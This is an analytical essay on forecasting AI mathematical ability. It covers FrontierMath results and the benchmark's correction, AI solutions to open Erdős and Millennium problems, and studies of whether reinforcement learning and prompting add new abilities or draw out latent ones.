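Epoch AI estimated a ceiling for the models of that date by extending the shrinking gains from repeated runs. It estimated that more runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might add seven points between them, and it allowed another six for all the other models, which gave a ceiling of 70%. Epoch AI described this as guesswork, and the result depends heavily on how the gains shrink. For ChatGPT Agent, it assumed that each doubling of the number of runs would add one point less than the doubling before, which left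 about six points to gain. But each observed gain was also about 83% of the one before, and if that ratio continued, the remaining gains would total nearly 20 points.

Epoch AI had separately extrapolated the trend in single-run scores and projected a score of 70% in the first half of 2026. It thought the pooled result made this plausible, because models had already solved nearly 70% of the problems at least once, and further training might only have to make them reliable. It also proposed checking later whether the gains came from problems that some model had already solved, which would mean models had become more reliable, or from other problems, which would mean they had gained new abilities.

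### The correction of the benchmark

By September 2026 the record was 94%, according to Todd. This figure appears to be for Tiers 1 to 3, since the 40% he gives for the end of 2025 is far above the Tier 4 record at the time. Between those dates, Epoch AI found that a large part of the benchmark was faulty.

OpenAI found more errors than expected in FrontierMath while testing its own models, according to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 search for suspect problems, which mathematicians then reviewed one by one. In May, Epoch AI estimated in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that about a third of the problems had fatal errors. It released the new version on 12 June, after finding errors of some kind in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 problems and removing 12.

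The October study allowed for errors in 10% of problems. If a third of the 290 had fatal errors, a model could earn credit on only about 193, unless it happened to give the same wrong answer as the answer key. Models had already solved 165, which would be 85% of those 193. The estimated ceiling of 70% would be slightly above the highest possible score. On the same assumption, about three quarters of the 125 unsolved problems had no correct answer that the grader would accept, so perhaps seven or eight of the ten in the check with 100 extra attempts were impossible.

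So the flattening curve probably reflected faults in the benchmark as well as limits in the models. Such faults also affected individual scores. A changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an error in the printed statement of one public sample problem, which several models had solved correctly as printed.

The correction also exaggerates how much models improved. A score of 29% on the old version might correspond to about 44% of the valid problems. In log-odds, the rise to 94% is nearly a fifth smaller from 44% than from 29%, but it is still very large for eleven months.

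The corrections are a bigger problem for working out where the gains came from. The corrected private set for Tiers 1 to 3 has 285 problems, and 94% of that is 268. At most 165 of these were in the October pool, so at least 103 were new. But Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in these tiers, so in principle every new solution could be to a problem that earlier models had no fair chance of solving. The totals alone don't show how much of the gain came from new ability and how much from better grading.

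### Reliability and new ability on Tier 4

Tier 4 offers better evidence, because Epoch AI kept count of which problems were new as each model arrived. Until June 2026 the private set had 48 problems. The counts for the first three dates come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and those for September from henry:

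| Date | Best single run | Solved at least once by any model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) | 19% |
| January 2026 | 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 35% |
| March 2026 | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 42% |
| September 2026, corrected version | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | 100% |

Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, models had solved 13 problems between them, and the best single run had solved nine. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 and four that no model had solved before. Of its net gain of six problems over the previous best run, two came from greater reliability and four were new. GPT-5.4 Pro gained another three, only one of which was new. When Epoch AI ran another version of GPT-5.4 ten more times, the model solved only one more problem that no model had solved before.

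Up to this point, the pooled share was a good forecast of how the best single run would later score. The best single run had passed October's pooled share by January and January's by March. A forecaster who expected the best model to match the current pool within about three months would have been slightly too cautious.

On the hardest tier, the pool of problems solved by March was a poor guide to the results in September. Models had solved 20 problems at least once by March, and by September they had solved all 41 that remained after the correction. At least 21 of the solutions were therefore new. Epoch AI had corrected only 12 problems in this tier, so at least nine of the new solutions were for problems that had not needed correction. The pool held nine problems in October 2025, and the same calculation from that date gives at least 20 of the 41. About half the final score or more therefore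 came from abilities that no run in October had shown.

A solution doesn't always show the ability that the problem's author wanted to test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved its new problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the author, that let it skip much of the work. Jay Pantone, who works in combinatorics, found that models had solved two of his problems with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Pantone also wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, and henry reports that Pantone considered Astra's solution quite close to his own.

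OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions, but the scores show no sign that its models benefited. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 50% of those that Epoch AI had held back. GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the held-back problems in Tier 4 and, by a smaller margin, did better on the problems OpenAI could see in Tiers 1 to 3, but neither difference was statistically significant.

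### How the forecasts from trends did

In August 2025, on the LEAP panel, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The 2026 figure assumed only a few points of progress in sixteen months. The record passed 32% a year early, on the old version of the benchmark, so the benchmark's correction doesn't explain why his forecast was too low. Epoch AI's pooled study, published two months after he made the forecast, found that some model had solved 57% of the problems at least once, which would have been a strong reason to go higher.

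Epoch AI's own extrapolation was much better. It predicted a score of 70% by mid-2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% by March, 20 points lower. But if a third of the problems were impossible, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 75% of the possible ones, and the projection was about right.

A cruder extrapolation also comes close. Models went from about 2% in November 2024 to 29% in October 2025, a rise of 3.0 in log-odds over eleven months, and another rise of the same size gives 89% in September 2026. The close match with 94% is partly luck, because the line has only two points, the early models ran under different settings, and the benchmark changed before the end. Still, on this benchmark, extrapolating in log-odds did at least as well as counting the problems that some model had already solved. The pool also identified many of the problems that models would later solve reliably, which a trend line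 cannot do.

### Open problems that nobody had given to a model

Every FrontierMath problem in Tiers 1 to 4 has an answer that its author already knows. An open problem is one that nobody has solved. When a model solves one, an existing model may already have had the ability, but no one had tried it on that problem. A newer model may have been able to do what older ones could not. Or the company may have used an unreleased model, in which case the ability could have existed for some time without outsiders knowing. These explanations can overlap, since an unreleased model is usually also a new one.

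The public record of successes is a poor basis for choosing between them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes but not failures. Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate. Companies have also often not disclosed their costs, their prompts or how much human experts helped.

Many of the early successes were on problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 of them, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. He and Adamczewski write that many of the ones AI solved were obscure. Mathematicians had forgotten them until the website appeared, and the solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. These problems had probably stayed open because nobody had looked for a solution. A few others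 were famous, such as Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been the subject of many papers before an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026.

The clearest case of an untried ability comes from a second Epoch AI collection, which consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. A computer program checks each proposed solution. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI doesn't give models a percentage score on these problems because some of them probably have no solution that the program could accept, and because it retires each problem once someone solves it.

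GPT-5.4 Pro solved nothing in this collection when Epoch AI tested it before release. In March 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got it to solve a problem from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had since tried several times to solve it themselves. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, another version of GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 could then also solve it at least some of the time in Epoch AI's standard setup.

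METR had already tested Opus 4.6 in February, so at least one model able to solve the problem existed before the solution was found. Revealing that ability took more attempts, or better ones. Someone forecasting progress from existing systems would hope to find cases like this, but it also means that Epoch AI's own first test was misleading. Brian's problem was in the collection's "Moderately Interesting" category, and he expected a solution to merit a paper in a standard specialist journal.

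In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is a famous claim about when a map made of polynomials has an inverse that is also made of polynomials. A few weeks later the same model, working without human help, scored zero on a set of 68 open Erdős problems. A model may therefore score low under fixed conditions and still help produce a major result when an expert picks the problem and guides the search.

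Until recently, few mathematicians were trying AI on their problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some people may have used AI without saying so, but such a fast rise suggests that many problems had never been given to a capable model before that summer.

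### Open problems that needed a newer model

Those 68 problems come from the best controlled experiment on the subject. Bloom chose the open Erdős problems he thought most interesting and difficult, each worth a paper in a high-level journal. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a limit of 72 hours and $300 of computation. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

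A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none.

With larger budgets and more attempts, Astra solved three others. One dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by finding a way to build sets whose largest number is smaller than any given fraction of 2^n.

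The repeated attempts help to separate the explanations:

| Erdős problem | Astra's successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

On problems 74 and 126, Astra succeeded ten times out of ten, while the other four models failed in all eight of their attempts. If each attempt had even a 50% chance of success, eight failures in a row would happen about once in 250 times. A newer model therefore seems to have been necessary, at least for finding a proof and writing it in Lean within the budget. An older model may have been able to find an argument that it couldn't formalise. Formalising a proof can add a great deal of work. The unit distance result took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

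The evidence is much weaker for problems 548 and 571. If the four older models had the same one-in-three chance of success that Astra showed, all four would still fail about 20% of the time with one attempt each.

Extra spending brought smaller returns, as it had for GPT-5 on FrontierMath. Astra's first run cost about $20,000 and solved two problems, and all its attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the extra attempts weren't systematic. Of the 63 problems Astra didn't solve, it attempted 56 two to five times each.

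Those failures turned out to be weak evidence that the problems were out of reach. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, less than two months after the announcement. Astra had not solved 12 of those 17 in Epoch AI's attempts. Many of the 17 solutions appeared in a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems have full solutions and another 27% have solutions for special cases. Of the 372, 42% come with a complete Lean proof. Only 78 are counterexamples, so most of the work was general argument rather than a search for a single object.

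OpenAI also reported trying about 4,000 problems, so its success rate was about 9%, or 6% for full solutions. That is higher than Astra's 3% on Bloom's problems, but the two sets differ in difficulty and OpenAI didn't require a Lean proof for every result.

The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. They infer that OpenAI didn't use the swarms of 10,000 agents it had used before. If failures cost as much as successes, trying all 4,000 problems would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, which many universities and foundations could afford. So vast computing power can't be the explanation for most of the 372 problems.

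The remaining factors are a better model and the decision to try thousands of problems at once. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't easily work out how much each factor contributed. An independent test from the same week suggests that much of the ability was already publicly available. First Proof (2026), a non-profit project, gave AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, an academic scaffold that uses Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Each of the ten was solved by at least one system. The known solutions were at most 12 pages long, so these problems were probably easier than most of those in OpenAI's release.

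One of OpenAI's results was much more significant than the others. It concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all of the function's nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians knew that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, but had never managed to narrow that range by any fixed amount. OpenAI's model proved that none is above 7/8, which by symmetry means that none is below 1/8. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis.

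Leech and colleagues note that this result didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and they infer that it needed far more than three hours of computation. The paper describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Human experts have since worked through the proof, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports.

### Two Millennium Prize problems

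In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That problem and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, in a file of 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs the next day to confirm that every step was valid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, also announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes that week.

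The median researcher in the December 2024 survey had expected these results around 2054, about 28 years too late. The respondents had all published at leading AI conferences. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that something like this would happen soon, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

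Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. He hadn't expected FrontierMath to saturate so fast, and he thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries. That gap did exist, but he misjudged how long it would take to cross. Around the start of September, Astra could solve nearly all of Tier 4 but only 3% of Bloom's open problems at $300 each.

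A survey of public models wouldn't have done much better. In March 2026, half a year before the Navier–Stokes solution, the best result in Epoch AI's collection of open problems was one of moderate interest. Pass@N helps little at that level because it leaves out problems that no model has ever solved, however close the models may be to solving them.

A survey of public models also cannot fully explain the two results in hindsight. The report by henry credits Astra with the recent breakthroughs on Millennium problems, and OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model had "already helped solve" long-standing open problems. The model therefore had this ability before outsiders could use it, and the older models' weak results on Bloom's problems suggest that they could not have done the same work.

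It is also unclear how much of the Riemann hypothesis proof came from Alpöge and how much from Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one in which two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument and wrote that it had "far outpaced" him near the end. Since he works at Anthropic, he may have had models and computing power that others lacked. But even if the same model were public, someone who knew less about where to look might not have found the proof with it.

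### What a survey of public models cannot see

Companies have been using unreleased models on research mathematics since at least early 2026. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems in an earlier round of First Proof in February. Anyone who tested only public models that month would have been testing older models.

Results can also stay private for a while. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) reports that Alpöge made his discovery on a Sunday night and asked Anthropic's chief executive about announcing it, because the company was about to sell shares to the public. He announced it that Friday, the day after trading began. A five-day delay hardly matters to a forecaster, but a less spectacular result could stay private for longer.

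Stock-taking assumes no new breakthrough, but a company may already have made one in a model it hasn't released. A survey of public models therefore gives a minimum for what AI can do at that date, and those models' failures reveal little about what the leading companies can do. When one of those companies releases a model, outsiders may see a sudden jump where its staff saw months of steady progress. Extrapolation that plots abilities against release dates places them too late, though a constant delay would shift the whole line without changing its slope.

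Early access to models narrows the gap. Epoch AI tested both GPT-5.4 and Astra before their release, so it was able to show that Astra could solve open problems that four earlier models couldn't. But the companies decide who gets this access and when, and they may have even newer models in training.

The gap is wider for anyone who relies on open-weight models, which outsiders can study most freely. First Proof included a system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The system cost about $2,000 to run and solved none of the ten problems, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than the best model of December 2025. Someone who surveyed only open-weight models would have found almost no sign of research ability in the same week that OpenAI published its results on 372 open problems.

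## Abilities drawn out of models that had already been trained

GPT-5.4 Pro failed to solve an open problem in Epoch AI's tests, then solved it when two people tried again. Researchers have known since 2022 that changing the request alone can raise a model's score a great deal. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima (2022) put "Let's think step by step" before each answer. With no further training, a model from the GPT-3 family went from solving 10.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K to 40.7%.

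The sentence "Let's think step by step" contains no mathematics, so it can't have taught the model how to solve the problems. It makes the model write more before it commits to an answer. A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so if it answers at once, it can do little of the calculation that a five-step problem needs. Writing out the solution lets the model use each result in the next step. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had got a similar effect a few months earlier by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. With those examples, the largest PaLM model beat a fine-tuned GPT-3 that used a second model to check its answers.

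### Converting a gain into training compute

Thirty points on GSM8K are hard to compare with ten points on a test of factual knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on one scale by asking how much more training would have had the same effect. They take the score that a model reaches with a new prompt, tool or scaffold, then estimate the training compute that a similar model would need to reach that score without it. The compute-equivalent gain is

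gain = C′ / C

where C is the compute that went into the model and C′ is the compute it would have needed.

Google trained versions of PaLM with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same 780 billion tokens. Prompting the smaller model to reason step by step raised its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, more than switching to the larger model did. With the same number of tokens, training compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the prompt was worth about a ninefold increase in training compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a ninefold increase takes about 16 months.

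Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5 on at least one test, and many had a gain above 20. These are some of their estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | about 9 on GSM8K | none | up to 10 times |
| Toolformer (a model that can use a calculator, search engine and other tools) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; little or none on translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
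| LATS (a scaffold that tries out and revises many pieces of code) | over 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200 times |
| InstructGPT (training on human examples and preferences) | over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other language tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

The largest figures are the least trustworthy, because they may arise only when extra training compute does little to raise the score on a test. If a technique adds ten points and ten times the training compute would add 20, the technique is worth about a 3-fold increase in compute. If ten times the compute would add only two points, the same technique is worth a 100,000-fold increase.

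This kind of calculation puts the gain at 1.2 million for Minerva, the system whose MATH score exceeded the forecasts for June 2022, though Davidson and colleagues themselves doubt figures of that size. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific papers with the mathematical notation kept intact, and had it generate many answers and submit the most common one. Even without this voting, a Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on MATH. The biggest surprise in that forecasting contest therefore came from further work on an existing model. However, the extra training used about a tenth as much compute as the original training, so it probably taught Minerva some mathematics as well as drawing out what PaLM could already do.

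Davidson and colleagues also checked their estimate for step-by-step prompting against a different family of models. The gain was only between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation is meaningless. They say the figures were lower because most of these tests involved less mathematics, and because the largest PaLM had seen too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. A gain of 1.5 is worth about three months of growth in training compute, rather than sixteen.

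### What reinforcement learning adds

Companies later began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, so users no longer had to ask for it. In this training, a program checks each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training teaches models to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

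Researchers compared models before and after further training, mostly Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and one Llama model with 8 billion. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The further-trained models were clearly better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up after tens to hundreds of attempts and usually went on to solve more of the problems.

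Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through its training. These are its results on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Steps of reinforcement learning | Score on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became nearly three times as likely to solve a problem on one attempt, but it could solve about 43 fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each. To see how both can happen, suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 10% of its attempts. Training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers its rate on the second to zero. Its average success rate rises from 10% to 45%, but with 50 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained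 model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made existing abilities reliable and did not add new ones. One trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its base model solved the same 19 and four more. They also tested a model that had learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model. It stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts they allowed, so their method can detect new abilities when training adds them.

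They go further and treat the base model's abilities as an upper limit on what the trained model can do. Their own results don't quite support this. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model never solved. After 150 steps of training, the Qwen model in the table also scored one point higher than its base model at 256 attempts on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

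### One training example, or none

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing abilities, it shouldn't need much training data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small Qwen model repeatedly on a single problem. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems.

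Training on another single problem, which involved finding the speed of the wind on a sail, also worked well. The base model could usually do everything except the last step, the cube root of 2,048, and the answer key had that slightly wrong (12.8 instead of 12.7). Such a problem can't have taught the model much mathematics, yet scores rose in every branch of mathematics on the test. Nearly any problem worked, except for a few so hard that the model rarely received a reward.

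However, some of the improvement had little to do with reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that much of the gain, even with the full set of problems, came from the model learning to present answers in the expected format. Encouraging more varied output, with no reward for correct answers, added 27.4 points. A base model that can do the mathematics but writes its answer in the wrong place will score badly, so almost any training that fixes this will appear to improve the model greatly.

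*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a way of choosing among a base model's possible answers that requires no further training. The method favours complete answers to which the model assigns a high probability, by raising each answer's probability to a power. With a power of four, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Results on a single attempt were about as good as those from reinforcement learning, and sometimes better.

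That result has not held up on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to three base models and recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH500. On AIME problems, the method brought no consistent gain over ordinary sampling. Their limit of 8,192 tokens per answer may have lowered the method's scores, since it nearly doubled the share of responses that never reached an answer. Even so, making a base model favour its most likely answers doesn't seem to account for most of what reinforcement learning does.

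### Lucky answers, model families and longer training

Critics of the idea that base models could already solve these problems point out that a model may reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. The risk grows with the number of attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

To check whether correct answers came from lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that looked easy to guess, then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones left. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, not counting one unclear case, and the trained model had one for four of six. On the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved, the counts were 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained one. The samples are small, but they give no sign that luck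 helped the base model more than the trained one.

Luck can also make a trained model seem to have new abilities. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) found 144 physics problems that only the trained model in a pair had solved. Only about five of them (3.5%) held up when Yang reran the models or read their solutions.

Another objection is that much of this research uses Qwen models. Wang and colleagues got similar improvements from a Llama model, so their result isn't confined to one family. But Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and the two often changed in opposite directions outside mathematics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) suggests that conflicting findings often come from differences in how well the base models already suit the task.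 Training on a single problem might therefore improve a model much less if it had seen little mathematics.

The most direct challenge comes from longer training. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base model could do. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2025 project called ProRL reported that longer training kept widening the range of problems its models could solve on some hard programming and unfamiliar tasks, but that the gains levelled off on others.

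Cheng and colleagues found a similar split with ordinary training. On most tests, especially in mathematics, their models solved fewer problems in 1,024 attempts after training than before. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, which the Qwen model could rarely solve, training on mathematics raised the share of problems it solved at least once from 34% to 51%.

Even this doesn't prove that the model gained a new ability. If its success rate on a puzzle is 0.01%, it has a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the rate to 0.1%, the chance becomes 64%. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that training can widen the range of problems a model solves by making rare strategies more common, without adding new ones. At such low rates, whether an ability counts as new depends partly on how many attempts are allowed. A forecaster would have had little practical use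 for an ability that appeared once in 10,000 attempts, but someone using PassUntil, which allows up to about 100,000, could have detected it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also tends to stay close to what a model can already do, partly because it needs successful attempts to reinforce. A common method has the model attempt a problem about eight times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight fail, there is nothing to reinforce, which happens 92% of the time when the success rate is 1%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a planned sequence of training problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Yang instead gave a model part of the reasoning for physics problems that it almost never solved, but this did not clearly improve its results on new problems compared with ordinary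 reinforcement learning.

### The dispute in late 2026

Two studies from October 2026 looked at what exactly changes when a model improves. Yang compared 20 publicly released models with the reasoning models they had started from, and divided each gain into three parts:

- *Finishing* is the gain from reaching an answer before the token limit.
- *Reliability* is the gain from being right more often once the model has reached an answer.
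- *Reach* is the gain from problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the same thing in reverse.

On physics, under the token limits used in training, the average gains were 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. Reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of the four sets of problems. Under tight limits, most of the change came from finishing, and the starting models could make up much of the difference when given more tokens. On one group of problems where training had helped under a limit of 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%.

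Yang's sample includes a later version of ProRL, whose entire gain on physics came from finishing its answers more often. This is evidence against the view that its abilities expanded generally, but the original claim was about other kinds of task, including programming, which Yang didn't test.

Zhang and colleagues ran a base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the solutions, but where the two models' first choices for the next token differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice. This happened for about 4% of tokens. The base model alone scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%, so these few replacements accounted for about nine tenths of the gain.

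Some of the replacements were trivial. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its score to 13.2%. But imitating the trained model's habits more widely made the base model perform worse. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, and when Zhang and colleagues inserted the word by a fixed rule, the base model's score fell to 4.5%. The base model needed the right choice at the right moment, and none of their simple rules provided that.

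With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model solved 61.6%, so the trained model's lead had disappeared, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The combination solved 67.5%. The trained model's choices were therefore useful for more problems than it solved by itself, and its own narrow range understates what the training added. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the combination found solutions the base model could never have produced.

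Most of the evidence from small models suggests that reinforcement learning makes them more reliable at what they can already do, rather than giving them new abilities. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a base model given 64 attempts solved all 29 GSM8K problems that its trained version seemed to have learned to solve. The paper also concludes that longer training can modestly improve reasoning. All these models are far smaller than frontier models, and companies generally keep the base versions of their best closed models private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the models for which it matters most.

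### Whether the reserve is growing

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities reliable, it should use up some of the reserve of abilities that nobody has yet drawn out. Results from Yue and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much, if we measure the reserve as the gap between the base model's score with one attempt and its score with 256. Training for 450 steps closed 68% of that gap on MATH500 and 31% on the harder competition problems.

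Some people think the reserve of undiscovered abilities is growing anyway, because companies move on to the next model before they have learned what the last one can do. Most of the abilities people now associate with GPT-3 were unknown when it came out. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often gain more than smaller ones from prompts and tools, which also suggests a growing reserve. Methods for drawing out abilities might also gradually work less well on models more capable than the people testing them.

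One counterargument is that reinforcement learning has already brought out much of what was easy to get. Reasoning models write out their steps without being asked, so the prompt that added 30 points to a benchmark score in 2022 now has little left to add. On this view, the remaining improvement comes mostly from using far more computation on each answer, which might show what models will be able to do six to twelve months later. FrontierMath results roughly fit that guess, since GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in a single run about seven months after GPT-5's release.

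Both sides could be right about different kinds of work. Companies have put a lot of effort into coding agents because a program can score their work and because they sell. They have done less training and scaffolding for tasks such as running a small shop, which may partly explain the mistakes agents make there. For a cautious estimate of the hidden ability, a forecaster could assume that a model might eventually do as well on messy work as it already does on the tasks it was trained for.

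A more direct test would be to take the best model from a year ago and see whether better prompts, tools and fine-tuning could bring it up to the level of today's best. Four older models failed at two of the open Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra solved every time, which hints that these methods often couldn't close the gap. But nobody had tried to get the most out of the older models.

Abilities that have yet to be drawn out of a trained model matter for safety testing, even if fewer of them remain. Davidson and colleagues advise developers to treat the results of dangerous-ability tests as the minimum a model can do. They also suggest a safety buffer, in which developers add protections before test results reach a worrying level, to allow for techniques that people discover later.

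### An agent too slow and expensive to sell

Ajeya Cotra has suggested a way to look at part of this reserve directly. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in 2025, Cotra and Narayanan discuss building an agent that can do a useful task, such as shopping or planning a wedding, but too slowly and expensively to be sold. The agent could check everything three times. Cotra wanted this as a preview, since a later, cheaper system might do the same work as a product.

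Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects AI to change the economy gradually. He argues that agents will have to learn from their failures inside real organisations, which takes time and needs people who will tolerate their mistakes. Mistakes also do more harm in some tasks than in others. A flawed research report is easier to live with than a wrong purchase, which may be why research tools became useful sooner than shopping agents.

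Cotra asked whether a reliable but uneconomic agent would change his mind. He said it would be "super convincing", because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. But he doubted that anyone could build one at the time, and he had seen no evidence that more computation could make agents reliable without new ideas. Cotra didn't predict the result herself, but she worried that companies might develop very general abilities through simulations and internal use, and that these would carry over to the outside world with little warning.

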